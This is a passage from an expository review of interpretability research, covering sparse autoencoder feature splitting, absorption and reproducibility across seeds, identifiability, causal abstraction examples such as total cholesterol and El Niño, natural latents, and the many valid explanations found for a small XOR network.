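| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
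| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The largest SAE had this general feature and separate features for each of the four beginnings. But it also had 128 active features per text, while the two smaller ones had 32. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar effect. In an SAE with about 65,000 features and 40 active, absorption affected 35% of the tokens starting with a given letter. Increasing the number of active features from 40 to 160 raised the share of cases where the parent feature was on along with a child feature from 41% to 91%.

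Even under this theory, the data determine when parent and child features are active but not the child's direction. If a child feature is active only when its parent is, one can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and raise the parent's value to compensate. The activations stay the same, and so do the inputs on which each feature is active.

In the Einstein experiment, Leask and colleagues had written the features of a large SAE as sums of broader ones. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, writing features of small SAEs as sums of features from the largest. For example, one feature in an SAE with 4,096 features responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had a separate feature for each. Since sums of features from either list can approximate features in the other, neither experiment alone can establish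 which features are elementary.

### Keeping several levels at once

Instead of hoping that the right size and sparsity will preserve broad features, one can change the objective to protect them. Bussmann and colleagues did this with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. They choose a series of sizes, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and train the SAE to rebuild the activation from the first 2,048 features alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on. The loss is the sum of the errors:

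Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m features. If the general feature for female words is among the first 2,048 and the one for "Lily" comes later, the general feature can't drop Lily without making the first reconstruction worse.

On artificial data with a known tree of 20 features, this method recovered the tree, while an ordinary SAE lost parent features whenever their children were active. The table compares the two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and an average of 40 active.

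| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE also did better in tests that remove one concept and leave others alone. Training took about 50% longer, but the gain is large relative to the extra training time. The method keeps broad and narrow features side by side, but it doesn't show how many levels the model has, because the researchers set the number of levels and their sizes.

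*Tree SAE*, by Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), makes the hierarchy explicit by giving every feature below the top level a parent and letting it be active only when its parent is. They found that this rule alone is a poor test of whether two concepts are related. It made a feature for words such as "today" and "morning" the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the first was weakly active on political words. They therefore also require both features' directions to point towards the narrower concept. On GPT-2 Small, their SAEs had more pairs that passed both tests than any of the alternatives. They also rebuilt the activations better than Matryoshka SAEs did, with about as little splitting and absorption, but many features never activated because the tree was rigid. Another hierarchical design, based on matching pursuit, gave the best reconstruction but had more splitting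 and absorption than an ordinary SAE.

A different remedy is to stop rewarding SAEs for distinctions that the language model doesn't use. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. When an ordinary SAE and a new one damaged GPT-2 Small's predictions equally, the ordinary one used 69 active features per token and the new one used 28. The new SAE's directions were also less bunched together, which suggests less splitting. Some of the fine divisions in an ordinary SAE therefore seem to help reconstruct activations but matter little to the model's predictions. However, the new SAE may produce the same predictions through different computations in the later layers, where the activations matched the original ones poorly. Adding a penalty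 for such mismatches largely fixed this, and the SAE still used only 37 active features per token. Both new versions took two to three and a half times as long to train as an ordinary SAE.

Researchers have since applied nested (Matryoshka) training to larger models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training fixed flaws in the earlier set. The same team says in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

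Features in these newer models still don't behave like separate parts. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should keep the features of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Wide SAEs trained on artificial data did roughly this. But when the researchers put up to five adjectives before nouns and gave the phrases to Gemma 3 models, features active on the noun switched off more than the small changes in meaning would suggest. The SAE may not be the only cause, since a language model can itself represent a noun differently after an adjective.

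### Does the best size depend on the task?

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task, but acknowledge that their methods can't determine that size in advance. The evidence that the choice matters is mixed. On *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, larger dictionaries generally give better reconstruction and features that are easier to interpret individually, but they can make it harder to isolate a concept unless the SAE is hierarchical. The best number of active features varied considerably between tasks, and 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. When Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, ordinary SAEs often did worse on such tests as they grew, while Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost all of them.

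For other uses, dictionary size hardly matters. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained probes on SAE features from Gemma 2 9B to classify texts. Smaller dictionaries did slightly better on average, but the trend was almost flat, and the researchers went on to use sizes from 16,000 to a million features. *Less is Enough* (2026), which uses SAE features to generate more varied training data, reports stable results from about 16,000 features to 131,000.

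The difference probably depends on how many features the user can combine. A probe given the features for all three kinds of base64 can add them up to recover the general feature, just as a linear model given every item of a personality questionnaire can reproduce the broad trait. Someone who wants to suppress base64 by switching off a single feature needs a list that includes the general feature.

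## The same feature search repeated with different random seeds

Two SAEs can learn different features even if they have the same dictionary size, training text and settings. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed. Fewer than half of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in the other.

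Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them. Each feature has a decoder direction and an encoder direction, which is used to detect the feature in an activation. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. On Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

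Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, and shared features had better descriptions on average. Even so, anyone who trains a single SAE will miss some interpretable features.

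Overlap fell as the number of features or active features grew, and rose with longer training. The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens strictly matched only 2% of the reference's features, and one trained on 50 million matched 29%. Yet the 5-million-token SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not show that the features would stay the same with more data.

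Overlap can be even lower in networks that don't model language. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained SAEs with 512 features on networks that solve physics equations. The average cosine between matched features from different seeds was 0.33 to 0.37, and only 1% to 2% of features exceeded 0.7.

### Why another study found high agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs can be consistent and that researchers should routinely report whether they are. Their best TopK SAEs, also trained on Pythia-160M, scored 0.80 for agreement between seeds. Much of the difference from 42% arises because 0.80 is the average cosine between matched decoder directions, while 42% is the share of features that pass a threshold. If two-thirds of the pairs were identical and the rest had a cosine of 0.4, the average would be 0.80. Song and colleagues also ignored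 the encoder directions, used half as many features, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

The two studies disagree about which type of SAE is more stable, and the differences described above don't explain why. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU activation and a penalty on the sum of the feature values were more stable than TopK SAEs, even when both had the same number of active features. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features, which agreed poorly between runs, so the ranking may depend on how well the training recipe prevents such features.

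Rare features were less consistent in TopK SAEs as well. Those active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. Pairs with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10, the pairs with the highest cosines averaged 8.3 and those with the lowest averaged 1.7.

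Song and colleagues used artificial data with known features to study the effect of dictionary size. With 800 true features and a dictionary of only 80, the average cosine was 0.75 between learned and true features and 0.60 between runs. With 80 true features and a dictionary of 160, these averages were 0.95 and 0.77. They attribute the second gap to spare capacity, which lets several learned directions match one true feature about equally well, so different runs can learn different ones. The two averages also cover different features, since only 80 of the 160 learned features can have a true match. Agreement between runs can therefore be low even when the true features are recovered well.

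### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

An average over two or three runs can't show whether every feature is somewhat unreliable or a few are very unreliable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. All of them processed the same billion tokens in the same order. The researchers took one SAE as a reference and calculated, for each of its features,

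p = (number of other SAEs with a matching feature) / 95

where a match is a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75. They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 0.95, which means a match in 91 or more of the other SAEs, and unstable if its rate was at most 0.05, which means a match in four or fewer. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. More than a third lay in between, although relatively few were near the middle. The rule let several features share a match, but requiring one-to-one pairs changed the results very little.

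The stable features contributed most to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by setting the values of randomly chosen features to zero. Because stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting unstable features still barely affected the reconstruction, while deleting stable ones damaged it considerably. GPT-2's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when the researchers replaced the original activations with the damaged reconstructions. These results are averages over ordinary text, though, and a feature with little average effect could still matter for an unusual input.

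Typical unstable features detected words beginning with "Tor" or containing "wr", while typical stable ones detected the phrase "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only a feature's description, GPT-5 correctly identified its group in 88 of 100 cases.

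The type of SAE made a large difference at similar numbers of active features.

| SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The results support Paulo and Belrose's ranking, but the most stable SAE reconstructed the activations worst. The share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens of training.

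Stability also varied between models and layers. For TopK SAEs of the same size, 22% of features were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2, but only 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B.

### Different axes for the same space

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one run's way of describing something that other runs describe with different directions. If some of the activations spread evenly over a plane, one SAE could use the axes x and y and another the rotated axes u and v, as with the dot's position. (An SAE whose values can't be negative needs one feature for each end of an axis, but the same freedom remains.)

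The old and new axes have a cosine of 0.71, just above the threshold of 0.7. In a four-dimensional space, a rotation can reduce the cosine between every old axis and every new one to 0.5 in absolute value. The matching rule would then find no shared features, even though the two SAEs covered the same space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They calculated the main directions along which one SAE's unstable features varied. These directions accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. The unstable features also occupied a smaller space than equally large sets of stable features, with an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80%. But a space of 450 or more dimensions is still large, and any two such spaces within 768 dimensions must partly overlap.

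The researchers found clearer evidence in artificial data, which they generated from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Of these features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly, although they spanned a similar space from run to run. All 20 features were real, since the researchers had used them to generate the data, but many combinations of directions in a plane add up to nearly the same point. The data therefore determined the space the features spanned but not the individual features. This mechanism is enough to cause instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

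### One dictionary, different codes

Two SAEs that learn identical directions may still activate different ones for the same input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore extends statistical identifiability (agreement between training runs) to cover both the dictionary of directions and the codes, which are the feature values the encoder assigns to each input.

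A dictionary with four directions in a plane illustrates the problem:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 0.5)/1.12, d₄ = (0.5, 1)/1.12

If each code may use two features, the point (1, 1) can be written as d₁ + d₂ or, apart from rounding, as 0.75d₃ + 0.75d₄. Two encoders with the same dictionary could therefore both reconstruct the point perfectly without sharing any active features.

The restricted isometry condition rules this out. It requires

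(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every list z with only a few non-zero values, where D is the dictionary and δ is a small number. In words, combining a few features must give a vector about as long as the list of their values, so the features can't cancel one another out. To tell apart two codes with k active features each, the condition has to hold for their difference, which can have 2k non-zero values. The two codes for (1, 1) differ by (1, 1, −0.75, −0.75), whose squared length is about 3.1. But both codes produce the same point, so D times the difference is zero, and the condition fails for any δ below 1.

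With thousands of features, there are too many combinations to check, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for features that are active in pairs of codes the SAE produces. They prove that two SAEs meeting this weaker condition have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from order and sign, if both reconstruct the data accurately and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. When they later used an AI model to help translate the proof into the proof-checking language Lean, they found that one assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it. The guarantee applies only to the kind of data used in training and doesn't imply that the features are the true ones.

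The identifiable SAE, or iSAE, changes a TopK SAE in two ways. It uses AbsTopK, a method from earlier work that keeps the k values largest in size, whether positive or negative, so a single feature can represent both ends of an axis. It also adds a penalty when features that are likely to be active together are far from perpendicular. A variant, iSAE-ME, has an encoder that revises its code over five steps, because a single step may be too simple to find the best code.

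The table shows the average agreement between seeds. The dictionary columns give the cosine similarity between matched directions. After matching, the code columns give the share of features active in either SAE that are active in both.

| SAE | Dictionary, artificial data | Codes, artificial data | Dictionary, Pythia-160M | Codes, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
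| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The TopK result on Pythia supports the distinction between dictionary and codes. Dictionary agreement was 0.81, about the same as Song and colleagues' figure, but code overlap was only 0.40. Each code had 40 active features, so this overlap means the two SAEs shared about 23 of them.

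The full method works almost perfectly on artificial data made from randomly chosen features, but the gains on the language model Pythia are mixed. Allowing negative values helped most there, while adding the penalty reduced the overlap. The five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error, 0.148 compared with 0.166 for TopK, but slightly less overlap than TopK. It did reduce the relative difference between the codes' numerical values from 0.49 to 0.30. On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty raised the code overlap from 0.52 to 0.59. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mainly from the difficulty of finding the best solution in training.

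### Penalties, pooling and anchors

A simpler remedy is to penalise large weights in the SAE. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. By Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule, the share of live features common to different seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also killed about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAE that Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than the percentage did, from fewer than 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison.

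They also tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it, but they tested only features with a valid automatic description. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, compared with 185 of 300 with it. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the rate with the penalty to 8.0%.

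Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting SAE briefly on about 2 million tokens. It had far fewer unstable features than the original and explained nearly as much variance. On standard tests, its score for finding a concept with a single feature rose from 0.66 to 0.67, and the score for its automatic descriptions rose from 0.82 to 0.85. It did slightly worse on two tests of removing concepts. The main drawback is that the method requires training several SAEs first. The brief training also made some of the chosen features less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

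In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed another approach, archetypal SAEs, which build each feature from representative data points so that training can't move it in an arbitrary direction. This improved stability in image models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text but couldn't get competitive reconstruction, so its benefit for language models is unproven.

### Plausible features in untrained networks

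Reproducibility is useful partly because a convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that the feature reflects anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar scores for both reconstruction and automatic descriptions. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the input text, so an SAE can find directions that respond to particular words.

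Gerasimov and colleagues found that reproducibility distinguished a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights. When they repeated their procedure on the random-weight model, many features still had good descriptions, but the stable share fell sharply, leaving most features unstable. A feature that returns in nearly every run is therefore better evidence of structure in the trained model than one that only has a good description.

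All the runs share a training objective that can produce the same "dog, except labradors" feature every time, so a feature's stability across seeds is not evidence that it is a basic unit of the model's computation. Instability doesn't show that a feature is false either, as the example of the 20 features in a plane demonstrates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. It also recommends testing whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether the feature affects anything else.

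## Cholesterol and a small logic network: whether interventions settle the level of description

Removing a feature to see whether a concept disappears is an intervention. Interventions suggest a general rule for choosing variables, which is to keep those that have a definite effect when changed. The identifiability theorems that use interventions don't test this rule, because they assume that someone has already decided what counts as changing a single variable.

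### Total cholesterol

The usual test case is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. In the textbook example, from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of LDL adds 1 to a person's risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. Raising total cholesterol by 10 then adds 10 to the score if only LDL rises, subtracts 10 if only HDL rises, and changes nothing if both rise equally. Predicting the effect requires knowing how much each kind will rise. Spirtes and Scheines call such a change an ambiguous manipulation.

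An experiment may not reveal the ambiguity. In the example, LDL and HDL are each either low or high, and a "medium" total means that one is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. A randomised trial of a drug that brought everyone's total to medium could give either figure, depending on the drug, and the results would not show that another drug might give the other. Observing untreated people with a medium total would give a third figure, about 0.61 at the example's frequencies, because most of them have high LDL.

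Spirtes and Scheines present the example as hypothetical, but Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues describe it as history in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), where they say that diet experiments reached conflicting conclusions. Drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart disease, so the example's logic is more reliable than its medical claims.

A coarse variable has a definite effect if all the detailed states it lumps together have the same effect. If τ(v) is the coarse value of a detailed state v, and do(v) means forcing the system into that state, then

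P(outcome | do(v)) = P(outcome | do(v′)) whenever τ(v) = τ(v′)

The sum of two quantities with linear effects has a definite effect only if both quantities have the same effect per unit. In Spirtes and Scheines's second set of numbers, a medium total leads to a 0.3 probability of heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol is high, so the total has a definite effect on heart disease. But it has no definite effect on another disease that only HDL causes, whose probability is 0.9 or 0.2 depending on which kind is high. Standard methods for inferring causes from data usually assume that such exact coincidences between effects don't occur. Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption because it would have ruled out a definite effect of the total.

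### The available actions and the rest of the list

Restricting how people can change the total also removes the ambiguity. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) gives the example of a limited set of diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL. If every available diet raises LDL by three units for each unit of HDL, raising the total by 10 raises LDL by 7.5 and HDL by 2.5. With the invented effects, the risk score then always rises by 5. Total cholesterol is therefore a good causal variable for anyone who uses only those diets.

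Even the direction of causation can depend on the available actions. In an example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), X₁ influences Y₁, while Y₂ influences X₂, and a researcher works only with the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's. A researcher who can change only X₁ will conclude that the X average influences the Y average, and one who can change only Y₂ will conclude the reverse. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that, for one set of actions, total cholesterol can be neither a cause nor an effect of heart disease, although the two are correlated.

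The rule also does not single out one description among those that keep all the detail. LDL and HDL can be replaced by their total T and their difference D = LDL − HDL, since each pair of values for T and D corresponds to exactly one pair for LDL and HDL. In the invented example, the risk score depends only on D. Raising T by 10 while holding D fixed adds 5 units of each kind and leaves the score unchanged, so the total now has a definite effect of zero. Its effect was ambiguous before because nothing else in the description specified what to hold fixed.

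These two descriptions differ in the same way as a dot's coordinates x, y and the rotated u, v. Someone who can set LDL and HDL freely can also set T and D freely, so experiments won't show that either pair is the real one. According to *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020), Frederick Eberhardt made this general point in 2016 with a two-variable example in which even interventions didn't settle the choice of variables.

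### When a coarse model agrees with a detailed one

Rubenstein and colleagues extended the condition for a single variable to whole models. A structural equation model has one equation for each variable, which calculates it from its causes and some noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations with fixed values. Let τ turn detailed states into coarse ones, and let ω turn each detailed intervention i into a coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed model if, for every allowed intervention,

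τ(P_detailed given do(i)) = P_coarse given do(ω(i))

Intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as summarising the intervention and running the coarse model. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention. If one detailed intervention adds further changes to another, the same must be true of their coarse versions.

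They prove that averages can meet this definition. For example, suppose two heaters warm two rooms. Each unit of power in the first heater warms one room by 3 degrees and the other by 1, while each unit in the second warms both rooms by 2. Either heater therefore adds a total of 4 degrees per unit. Raising the average power by one unit requires two more units in total, which add 8 degrees across the two rooms, so the average temperature rises by 4 degrees however the power is divided between the heaters. The theorem requires the heaters to have equal totals, but their effects on each room can differ.

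The result also depends on which interventions are allowed, and it covers those that set both heaters at once. If someone fixed one heater and let the other vary, the average power would still vary, so no coarse intervention would correspond to fixing just one heater. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that allowing more interventions can make an exact transformation inexact.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that the definition is too permissive. Any two models, however unrelated, are exact transformations of each other if each has only one possible outcome and no interventions are allowed. In another example, one model has a variable that copies another, while a second model has two independent variables that experimenters may set only to equal values. The two models behave identically under the permitted interventions, so each qualifies as a high-level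 description of the other.

Their stricter definitions remove these cases by deriving ω from τ and requiring agreement under all background conditions. The strictest, constructive abstraction, divides the detailed variables into separate groups and calculates each coarse variable from one group. It also requires every possible intervention on the coarse variables to make sense. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction, and particularly useful for AI models.

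This rules out some natural-looking summaries. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, summarised by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts cannot differ by more than 2,500 and cannot be set independently. A single count for the combined area of both halves passes the test.

Many summaries still count as exact transformations, including one that leaves every variable as it is, and Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among them. Beckers and Halpern say that which differences are inessential depends partly on who is judging. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also allows coarse models that are only roughly right, with an error that depends on how the modeller measures distance between outcomes.

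### Grouping states by their effects

One can also construct a summary from the effects of interventions, instead of testing one that someone has proposed. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) puts two images in the same group if showing either one gives the same probability of a chosen behaviour. The groups are the values of a new variable, which keeps everything in the image that affects the behaviour and nothing else. For each choice of behaviour, there is exactly one such grouping.

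The cholesterol example shows how much the grouping depends on the outcome. The table gives the probability of disease for each combination, for Spirtes and Scheines's two versions of heart disease and for the disease that only HDL causes.

| HDL, LDL | Heart disease, opposite effects | Heart disease, equal effects | Disease caused by HDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Low, high | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
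| High, low | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| High, high | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Number of groups | 4 | 3 | 2 |

If the effects are opposite, every combination is its own group. If they are equal, the groups are the three levels of total cholesterol. For the last disease, the groups are the two levels of HDL. Doctors interested in heart disease would therefore need different variables for the same blood than doctors interested in the other disease, and both choices would be correct. The method also doesn't determine whether four groups make one variable with four values or two variables with two values each.

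Testing every image to find the groups by experiment would take too long, so Chalupka and colleagues start from groups of images that predict the behaviour equally well. In their example, a hidden cause makes vertical bars appear in images and also makes the behaviour more likely, while horizontal bars affect the behaviour directly. Both kinds of bar predict the behaviour, but painting in a vertical bar does not change it. Chalupka and colleagues prove that the groups based on effects can almost always be formed by merging predictive groups, without splitting any, so one experiment per predictive group is enough.

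*Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the Pacific climate. El Niño is a recurring period of unusually warm water in the eastern Pacific, and La Niña is its cold counterpart. The data were 13,140 pairs of maps from 1979 to 2014, each pairing a wind map with a sea temperature map. The researchers trained a network to predict temperature from wind and grouped the wind maps that gave similar predictions. They then grouped the temperature maps by how common similar maps were under each group of wind maps.

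When the method divided the temperature maps into four groups, one matched El Niño and another La Niña, although the method had no information about when either had occurred. About 75% of the maps in the first group met the official temperature threshold for El Niño, and about 85% of those in the second met the one for La Niña. It was hard to get results as good with ordinary clustering of the temperature maps, even with more groups. When the researchers shuffled the wind and temperature maps to break the link between them, the two groups disappeared.

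The evidence supports El Niño as a useful category for the relation between wind and temperature, but it doesn't establish the right level of detail. Chalupka and colleagues call their choice of four groups "rather arbitrary". With two or three groups, the method couldn't isolate El Niño, and with more than four it divided El Niño and La Niña into smaller types. In theory the effects determine the number of groups, but exactly equal effects almost never occur in nature, so researchers have to decide which differences to ignore. The data were also purely observational, and sea temperature affects wind as well as the reverse, so states in the same group may not have the same effect on the other variable.

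*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) argues that coarse causes cannot be defined arbitrarily and that whether they exist is an empirical question. The El Niño study is consistent with this if the question specifies the outcome and the tolerance.

### Natural latents: what different describers must share

John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents tries to show that some coarse variables don't depend on who is describing the world. It considers two people who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. If the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, a hidden variable Λ is a natural latent when it meets two conditions:

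- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

If Λ meets the redundancy condition and another variable Λ′ meets the mediation condition, then Λ must be a function of Λ′. Redundancy means we can calculate Λ from either X₁ or X₂ and get the same answer. Mediation means X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ′ is known, so the two calculated values are independent too. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Λ′ determines Λ. If both variables meet both conditions, each is a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which the conditions hold only approximately.

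If the measurements are precise enough, either of two blood samples from the same patient reveals the patient's levels of LDL and HDL. Once these levels are known, the remaining variation in one sample is unrelated to that in the other, so the pair of levels is a natural latent. Total cholesterol alone is not, because even when the total is known, the LDL reading from one sample still helps predict the reading from the other. Adding the first sample's measurement error to the pair would also fail to give a natural latent, since the second sample doesn't reveal that error.

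This is a stronger result than consistency between models, because it rules out including or omitting information at will. But two describers may still divide the shared information differently, since the total and difference meet both conditions as well as LDL and HDL do. The result also requires them to agree on the observations and on how these divide into parts. If the laboratory reported only total cholesterol, the natural latent would be the total.

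Often no natural latent exists. In the earlier model of mental tests, vocabulary and reading scores are independent given verbal ability, but a single test captures only 64% of the variance in verbal ability. A set of ten such tests would capture 95%, so two sets of ten would come close to meeting the redundancy condition. The theory therefore works best for properties that can be estimated from many different parts of a system, such as the temperature of a gas, which can be measured in any large part of it.

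### Forty-five thousand readings of one small network

A neural network is the best case for interventions, because researchers can set any neuron to any value and rerun the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this control is enough to identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check possible explanations exhaustively.

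Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways. They may start with a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, and then work out what each neuron computes. Or they may start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. Several algorithms compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

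Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, requiring the gates to fit the neurons' activations on the data. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. A cut-off of 0.2 makes it an OR gate, and a cut-off of 0.6 makes it an AND gate.

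When they started with algorithms, they tested only two of the 56 formulas for XOR that their search produced. They used interchange interventions, which copy the activations of some neurons from a run on one input into a run on another. If those neurons carry an intermediate value of the algorithm, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 different assignments to neurons.

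So many explanations passed the tests partly because the tests compare outputs. When a value passes through several neurons on its way to the output, changing it at any of them can have the same effect, so the test can't show which neuron is the value's proper location. An explanation can also pass without covering every neuron or the full range of a neuron's activation. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction would require an explanation to account for all the network's states.

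As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. No network had exactly one interpretation under the circuit method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment under the algorithm method. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once lowered the counts, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

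### Circuits in pretrained language models

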